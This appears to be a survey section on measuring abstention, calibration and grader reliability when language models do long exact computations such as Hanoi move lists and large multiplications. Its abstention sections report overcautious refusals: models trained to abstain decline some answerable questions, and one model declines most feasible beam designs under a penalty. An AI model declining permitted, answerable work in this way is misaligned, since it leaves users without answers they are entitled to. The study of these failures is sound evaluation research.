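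GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence, measured from token probabilities, was about 77%. To test whether confidence affects this choice, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated confident from unconfident trials. This mainly changed how willing the model was to answer. Abstentions fell from 66.5% with the strongest shift toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift toward high confidence, while accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

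The models also followed instructions about when to abstain, but imprecisely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time if told to do so below 46% confidence, although it should have answered. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used one that worked, which shows that a low abstention rate can come from the wording of a prompt.

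This study used only multiple-choice questions, as did Kumaran's, apart from one set of free-form expert questions. With four options, the probability of a single token is the model's probability for the whole answer. No single token gives the probability of a long product or a list of moves, so evaluators would first have to show that some measure of confidence predicts success on these tasks.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

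Right-or-wrong scoring gives a model no reason to abstain. An answer with a 28% chance of being right scores 0.28 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) shows that four widely used benchmarks give no points for abstaining. On one of them, the multiple-choice test MMLU, a random guess scores 0.25 on average. The paper also cites Kalai and colleagues, who call for new scoring rules on the leading benchmarks and for tests at explicit confidence targets.

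A penalty for wrong answers can make a model answer only when its confidence is above a chosen level t. Give one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining, and subtract a penalty k for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) · k

Answering and abstaining should be equally good when c = t. Setting t − (1 − t) · k = 0 gives

k = t / (1 − t)

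For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

With a per-step accuracy of 0.995, the Hanoi puzzles work out as follows.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a correct list | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | +0.42 |
| 6 | 63 | 73% | −0.08 |
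| 7 | 127 | 53% | −0.88 |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | −1.89 |

A calibrated model should answer the five-disk puzzle and abstain when there are six or more disks. A model that is 99.5% confident on every puzzle will answer them all, and the penalty will reveal its overconfidence. However, the score does not distinguish a well-judged abstention from a refusal based on length, since both earn zero.

### Reasoning training and missing information

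Most research on abstention uses questions that lack something the model needs. Ravikumar reports that models abstained 24% less on average after reasoning training on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 such question sets. That figure comes from only two pairs of models.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared more pairs of ordinary and reasoning models on questions from AbstentionBench and school mathematics problems with one value missing. Overall, the ordinary models were better at abstaining from unanswerable questions than at answering the others, while the reasoning models were worse at abstaining. The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning training, although the two versions of a model can also differ in other parts of their training.

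The reasoning models often identified the missing information in the first quarter of the trace but kept reasoning. The 83 people in a smaller comparison took about as long on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a reward that penalised continued reasoning after the model had determined whether information was missing. Abstention performance improved by an average of 14.7%, and traces became 44% shorter.

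*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models noticed that a question lacked necessary information and how often they abstained. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 noted the missing information in 45.3% of its traces but abstained in only 18.6%. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. The researchers trained both models to state whether a question was answerable before solving it, and to stop if it wasn't.

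| Method | DeepSeek: abstains when information is missing | DeepSeek: correct on complete questions | Qwen3: abstains when information is missing | Qwen3: correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.6% | 91.8% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Prompt to check for missing information | 52.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Reward for correct answers and abstentions | 52.7% | 90.3% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
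| Training to judge first | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

A prompt alone produced most of the improvement in Qwen3 and about half of it in DeepSeek. The original models could therefore abstain much more often than they did. After training, both models abstained almost every time they detected a gap, so nearly all of Qwen3's remaining failures came from gaps it didn't detect.

These results don't show that reasoning training makes models overconfident about long computations, because a request for 1,023 Hanoi moves contains all the information the model needs. The reason to abstain is the risk of a slip. Gu and colleagues' remedy could even do harm on such requests. After their training, the models gave no substantive answer to 5–8% of complete questions, up from none. DeepSeek's responses to complete questions fell to about half their previous length, and Qwen3's to less than a third.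 Someone would have to test whether a model trained this way still writes out a long list that it could complete.

### Calculating a limit without acting on it

A model can also fail to abstain when it has worked out that a request is impossible. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the load would collapse the beam or the speed would burst the disk, so at least one of the requested quantities did not exist.

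Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted beams loaded 10% or 30% beyond collapse and labelled the problem "solved", although they could calculate the limits precisely in separate questions. When Opus 5 had to give a full answer, it accepted 21 of 40 new impossible beam or disk designs, and in ten of those 21 answers it said that the load or speed was beyond the limit. When asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 possible ones.

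Yang and Wang tested whether a model accepts an impossible problem so that it can still report the quantities that do exist. They varied how many valid quantities they asked for. Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 beams when they asked for no valid quantities and 18 of 20 when they asked for three. If the explanation were right, it should have rejected fewer beams as the number grew.

They also tried a penalty of nine points for a wrong answer, which is t/(1 − t) for t = 0.9. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, without false alarms. But Claude Haiku 5.5 also declined 16 of 20 possible beams, so more abstention doesn't always mean better judgment. Even with no penalty, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main tests and accepted all 70 possible ones.

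This suggests that evaluators of long computations could ask a model, in a separate call, whether it can complete the task exactly. The model's answer may differ from what it does when asked for the result. The comparison with the beam is loose, because a beam's limit can be worked out from the data in the question, while a model's chance of listing 255 moves correctly depends on its own error rate.

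### Testing confidence on long computations

An evaluator could run the Hanoi puzzle 100 times at each size from five to eight disks and ask the model for a confidence rating before it starts and again after it finishes. If per-step accuracy is 0.995, the first rating should fall from 86% at five disks to 28% at eight. If it stays near 99%, the rating doesn't account for the length of the task.

The evaluator has to calculate AUROC separately for each size. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 86% for every five-disk run and 28% for every eight-disk run. These ratings don't distinguish right lists from wrong ones at either size, but their AUROC over both sizes together is about 0.80 because longer puzzles fail more often. Only ratings that differ between runs of the same size can identify the runs that went wrong.

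To test whether sample agreement distinguishes the causes of failure, the evaluator needs runs with a known cause. A program can find the first wrong move in each list. The evaluator can then check whether lists with slips at different moves differ from one another, and whether lists that share a first error agree.

To test abstention, evaluators could set the same 255-move puzzle with penalties of 1/3, 1 and 3 points for a wrong answer, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. A calibrated model with a 28% chance of success should answer at the lowest penalty and abstain at the other two. Evaluators could also ask the model to copy out a finished list, as in the test for early stopping, to see whether length alone makes it decline. If a model that copies reliably also abstains from copying, its abstentions on the puzzle are poor evidence that it can judge its own chance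 of error.

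## Audits of answer parsers and graders

Confidence tests, like most of the methods described so far, depend on knowing which answers were right. If a grader marks a fifth of a model's correct products wrong, a well-calibrated model looks overconfident, and a new prompt that only tidies the format appears to improve the model's arithmetic. Evaluators therefore also have to test the software that turns an output into a score.

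### From raw output to score

Grading software processes a model's output in four stages. It first reads the stop reason, a field that shows whether the model ended the output itself or reached the output cap. The parser then searches the text for the answer. Normalisation puts the extracted text into a standard form, for example by deleting commas and spaces. Finally, an equivalence check compares the normalised text with the correct result.

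Suppose a model answers 74,829 × 6,153 with "The product is 460,422,837." The stop reason is normal, the parser extracts the number with its full stop, normalisation removes the commas and the full stop to give 460422837, and the check finds a match. Long computations can cause problems at each of these stages.

| Output | What the software may do | How the run then looks |
|---|---|---|
| "460,422,837" | Read the first comma as the end of the number | A wrong answer, 460 |
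| "4.60422837 × 10⁸" | Fail to recognise scientific notation | A wrong or missing answer |
| 60 moves, "...", then the last move | Delete the dots and join the two parts | An illegal move at step 61 |
| "460,322,837. No, the carry is 2, so 460,422,837." | Take the first number | An uncorrected slip |
| The product in the trace, nothing in the reply | Read only the reply | An unfinished computation |
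| A list of moves ending "disk 3 from peg 1 to" | Drop the incomplete move and grade the rest | A list that the model ended early |

A parser's fallback rule can hide the fact that a response was cut off. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a study in which one model reviews another's answers, takes the answer from a labelled line, or uses the last number in the response if that line is missing. If a multiplication reached the output limit after its third row, this rule would return that row's partial product, such as 7,482,900, as the final answer. The run scores zero either way, but the record would show a wrong product instead of a missing answer.

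Grading software can also count missing text as a pass. In an early run of the same study, a provider's rate limit left the review empty on 29% of problems, and the software recorded each empty review as approval. The researchers noticed the error, shortened the reviewer's input and reran every review.

### How four checkers treat the same answers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four answer checkers without running a language model. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection is the checker's error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In the default version of one widely used checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the errors. That version accepted ½ but rejected ½ followed by a full stop or a new line.

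One checker accepted all numbers in scientific notation, two accepted none, and the fourth returned no verdict on them. Xin treats this as a difference in design, not a defect. The fourth checker was right whenever it gave a verdict on a rewritten answer, but it did so for only 87.3% of them. If an evaluator's software scores a missing verdict as zero, the other 12.7% count as failures even though the checker never rejected them. Models don't use all these formats equally often, so Xin's rates don't show how many points a particular model would lose.

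The fourth checker also accepts any number within 0.01% of the correct one, a fault that is especially serious for long computations. Once the correct result reaches 10,000, the checker passes answers that are off by one. For 460,422,837, the margin is about 46,000, so it would reject the slip 460,322,837 but accept the copying error 460,422,387 and the rounded figure 460,400,000. In a 40-digit product, the last 35 digits could all be wrong and the answer would still pass.

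A grader with no numerical tolerance can still accept wrong answers. If it converts answers to ordinary floating-point numbers, it keeps only about 16 digits, so it misses an error in the middle of a 40-digit product. Comparing the digits as text, after deleting separators, avoids both the tolerance and the rounding.

### Recording how a run ended before grading it

Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, kept a two-layer record of each output. The first layer contains the stop reason, the length, whether a final answer appeared and whether the parser could read it. The second contains the verdict, which grader gave it and how the researchers chose outputs to regrade. They completed the first layer before any language model judged the answers, so changing the grader can't alter it.

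They use three codes for outputs that stopped at the cap or had no readable answer:

- **LMF** (length, missing final): the run hit the cap and has no readable final answer.
- **LFP** (length, final present): the run hit the cap but has a readable final answer.
- **NLU** (non-length, unparseable): the run ended without hitting the cap, but the parser can't read an answer.

LMF corresponds closely to a cut-off. In a long computation, an LFP output needs to be checked again, because a number cut off after "460,422" is readable but incomplete. NLU can cover a refusal, a curtailed attempt or a missed answer, and evaluators can distinguish these only by reading the text.

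The study covers 2,550 outputs from three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models. The questions were 150 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 150 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. All 1,500 ARC outputs had a readable answer, but some of the MATH outputs did not.

| Models | Cap in tokens | MATH outputs | LMF | LFP | NLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2,048 | 450 | 49 | 1 | 3 |
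| DeepSeek | 2,048 | 300 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 8,192 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the higher cap, three of the five cut-off DeepSeek responses ended in right answers and two in wrong ones. Yang and Hou didn't run Qwen on MATH with the higher cap, so we don't know how many of its 49 cut-off responses would have finished.

They also switched off the models' thinking mode. With thinking on, cut-offs would probably be far more common, because the reasoning trace can use up the cap. The counts are therefore a poor guide to reasoning models. The test also used competition problems, which are not long exact computations, but the method of recording works for both reasoning models and long computations.

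### An audit that reversed a ranking

With a 2,048-token cap, a rule-based grader marked 82.9% of Qwen's MATH outputs and 75.0% of DeepSeek's as correct, so Qwen led by 7.89 points. Yang and Hou then asked three language models to judge answers that the grader had marked wrong. When they counted one of these answers as correct only if all three judges accepted it, DeepSeek led by 6.89 points.

This reversal shouldn't be attributed to better grading alone, because the judges saw 24 of Qwen's 77 failures but 70 of DeepSeek's 75. Only answers they saw could change from wrong to right, so the audit could raise Qwen's accuracy by at most 5.3 points and DeepSeek's by up to 23.3. The audit also left out answers already marked correct, so it couldn't lower either score.

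Most of this inequality comes from the cut-offs. Of the 53 Qwen failures that the judges didn't see, 49 had no final answer to judge. The other four could have added at most 0.9 points to Qwen's score, so judging them would have left DeepSeek ahead. But Qwen lost 9.2 points more than DeepSeek to cut-offs, which is more than DeepSeek's lead, so a higher cap could change the ranking again.

The judges may also be wrong. Across both caps, they unanimously accepted 118 of 164 answers that the rule-based grader had marked wrong, and a majority accepted 134. They made no mistakes on 100 control answers, but no person checked the disputed ones.

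### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

A grader's false rejection rate is the share of right answers it marks wrong, and its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it marks right. Studies don't always use these denominators, so their figures are easy to misread.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 responses to mathematics problems that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of the responses were right. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on only one. The most common cause of the checker's errors was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and notation.

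The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The researchers generated four responses for each of about 250,000 problems. If nearly all the responses had an answer in the required format, the checker accepted roughly 770,000 and wrongly rejected 87,000, a false rejection rate of about 10%.

That rough estimate is close to a direct measurement in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading. The first two rows below come from the same set of 500 mathematics problems. The third comes from a test with artificially corrupted answers.

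| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as verifier | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions | 39.2% | 2.0% |

These figures support using rules to grade long exact computations. The answer is a number or a list that a program can compare exactly, and a wrong 40-digit product looks just as plausible as the right one. A language model can still help find the answer in a messy output, as long as a program does the comparison. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, lists approximate answers to numeric questions (an answer like "about 460 million") among the patterns that often confuse its language-model grader.

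Extracting the answer from a model's output is a large source of error. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which changing only the extraction method moved MATH scores by up to 10 points, more than many of the differences that evaluators try to explain.

### Leaving out unreadable outputs

An evaluator has to decide how to treat outputs in which the parser finds no answer. Counting them as wrong mixes answers the parser missed with real failures. Excluding them can distort the results more, as this invented example with 100 runs per length shows.

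| Task | Right | Wrong | No readable answer | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, readable answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Long | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 80% |

Excluding responses that lack a tagged answer can hide the entire decline in accuracy on longer procedures. This is a real risk because Panda and colleagues found fewer tagged answers as procedures got longer. Apple's format filter on the puzzle runs raises the same concern.

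*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on tasks such as adding or sorting up to 64 numbers. The parser looks for a boxed answer, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", then for a result in a block of code, and finally for a number in the last lines. The researchers checked it by hand on 500 responses and report a 98.7% success rate, with wrong extractions in 0.9%. The last-lines rule handled 4.2% of the responses and extracted a wrong answer from 8.7% of those.

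In the reported breakdown, 47% of the parser's failures came from contradictory answers, 31% from answers buried in thousands of tokens, and 22% from outputs such as endless repetition. A 1.3% failure rate on 500 responses is only six or seven failures, too few to produce those percentages, so the breakdown probably comes from a larger set.

The researchers say these failures should be excluded from accuracy because they are the model's fault. That is a better reason to include them, since a user who receives an endless repetition doesn't have an answer. However, the paper's pseudocode appears to count every response, so it is unclear whether the published scores exclude any.

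On sorting tasks, the parser accepts a list only if it contains the right numbers in the right order, so an incorrectly sorted list counts as unreadable. If an evaluator then excluded unreadable outputs, any model that sorted at least one list correctly would score 100%.

Other measures can hide missing answers too. In *Aletheia* (2026), a small model trained to compare programs gave a readable verdict in only 43% of its responses, but still did well on a ranking measure that treats an unreadable verdict as a tie. The researchers recommend reporting the share of readable outputs alongside such measures.

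### Correcting a score for grader errors

If evaluators know both error rates, they can estimate the true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let r be the false rejection rate, a the false acceptance rate and θ the true accuracy. The grader passes the right answers that it doesn't reject and the wrong ones that it accepts:

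observed accuracy = θ · (1 − r) + (1 − θ) · a

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed accuracy − a) / (1 − r − a)

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. An observed accuracy of 60% then implies a true accuracy of (0.60 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 66%.

The same grader makes a weak model look better than it is. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true accuracy of a / (a + r), here about 17%, and below that the observed score is too high. On a task so long that the model never succeeds, the observed score would still be 2%, which someone could mistake for occasional success.

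The error rates are estimates too. If the 10% comes from 100 right answers that a person checked, the real rate could plausibly be between 4% and 16%, and the corrected accuracy between 62% and 71%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty.

### When the correction fails

With very few labels, the correction formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to four results on a film catalogue, where one of the error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the corrected rates were negative. A grader that never reports a positive is a worse case because, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out, reweighting cannot recover a missing signal. If a parser misses every 1,000-digit answer because the model breaks it into lines, the observed accuracy is zero, and evaluators can find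 the true accuracy only by checking the raw outputs.

The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same across all the runs it covers. On long computations, they may rise with the length of the output, since a longer answer has more separators and line breaks and a longer reply has more numbers that a parser could pick up by mistake. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% on both short and long tasks, and the grader accepts 2% of wrong answers. It rejects 5% of right answers on the short tasks and 40% on the long ones. An evaluator who corrects both scores with a single false rejection rate of 10% gets this result:

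| Task | True accuracy | Observed accuracy | Corrected with one rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| Long | 60% | 36.8% | 39.5% |

The grader alone produced a 21-point fall, and the correction widened it to 24 points. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring the grader's error rates separately at each length.

A parser's or grader's error rate can also depend on which model it is evaluating. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) checked 5,760 extractions by a language-model parser and found it right on 98.6% of one model's outputs but only 93.5% of another's. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that language models detect weak models' errors more easily, partly because weak models contradict themselves. A judge can therefore accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's.

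*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates for two models can reverse a comparison between them. The correction divides by 1 − r − a, so a poor judge magnifies any mismatch in error rates. On biology questions, with the same judge, 1 − r − a was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one such comparison, the correction confidently favoured the less accurate model.

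### What to record for each run

Yang and Hou could not run another parser on Qwen's MATH outputs because they had not kept the full text. Saving the raw output is therefore the first requirement. The other fields below follow from the errors described so far, and several also appear in the reporting advice of Yang and Hou, of Xin, and of Gupta and Joshi.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Model version, exact prompt, effort and temperature settings, output cap |
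| Ending | Stop reason, and tokens used in the trace and the reply |
| Answer | The exact text extracted, the rule that found it, and whether it came from the reply or the trace |
| Grader | Name, version, and settings such as tolerance |
| Verdict | Right, wrong or no verdict, with crashes and timeouts under "no verdict" |
| Hand check | Whether a person checked the run, and with what result |

These fields let a reader calculate accuracy both over all runs and over readable answers, and see how much of the difference comes from the cap.

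### A blind check of zeros and passes

Checking only the outputs that a grader scored zero can reveal correct answers it rejected, but not wrong answers it accepted. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), one of the researchers judged 101 outputs that the grader had accepted and 76 that it had rejected, and disagreed with two decisions in each group. In one of the wrong rejections, the model had correctly reported that no counterexample existed, much as a model might correctly report that a puzzle is unsolvable.

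The reviewer must not see the grader's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed it, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls people towards agreement. A blind check of long computations could work as follows:

1. Group the runs by model and task length, and split each group into passes and zeros.
2. Draw a random sample from each part, using as many different problems as possible.
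3. Remove the model's name, the extracted answer and the verdict, and shuffle the outputs.
4. Ask a reviewer to mark where the final answer begins and ends, or to record that there is none.
5. Let a program compare the marked digits or moves with the correct result, because people easily miss a wrong digit in a 40-digit number.
6. Have a second reviewer repeat part of the sample, and only then look at the original verdicts.

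*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that grader errors on responses to the same prompt tend to occur together, so checking ten outputs from one problem reveals less about a grader than checking one output from each of ten problems.

*SimpleQA Verified* graded each response ten times and manually reviewed the responses whose grades disagreed most. This finds the grader's faults quickly, but it can't measure how common they are, because the sample isn't random and misses errors that the grader makes every time.

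Suppose 1,000 runs produce 600 passes and 400 zeros. A reviewer checks 100 of each and finds one wrong answer among the passes and 16 right answers among the zeros. Scaling up gives an estimated 6 false passes and 64 missed right answers, so about 600 − 6 + 64 = 658 answers were right. The estimated accuracy is 65.8%, plus or minus about 3 points. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that were scored zero, so it is 64 / 658, or 9.7%, rather than the 16% of zeros that were right.

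This calculation doesn't assume constant error rates, because the sample comes from the same runs as the score. To tell whether accuracy really falls between two lengths, the evaluator needs a separate sample at each length.
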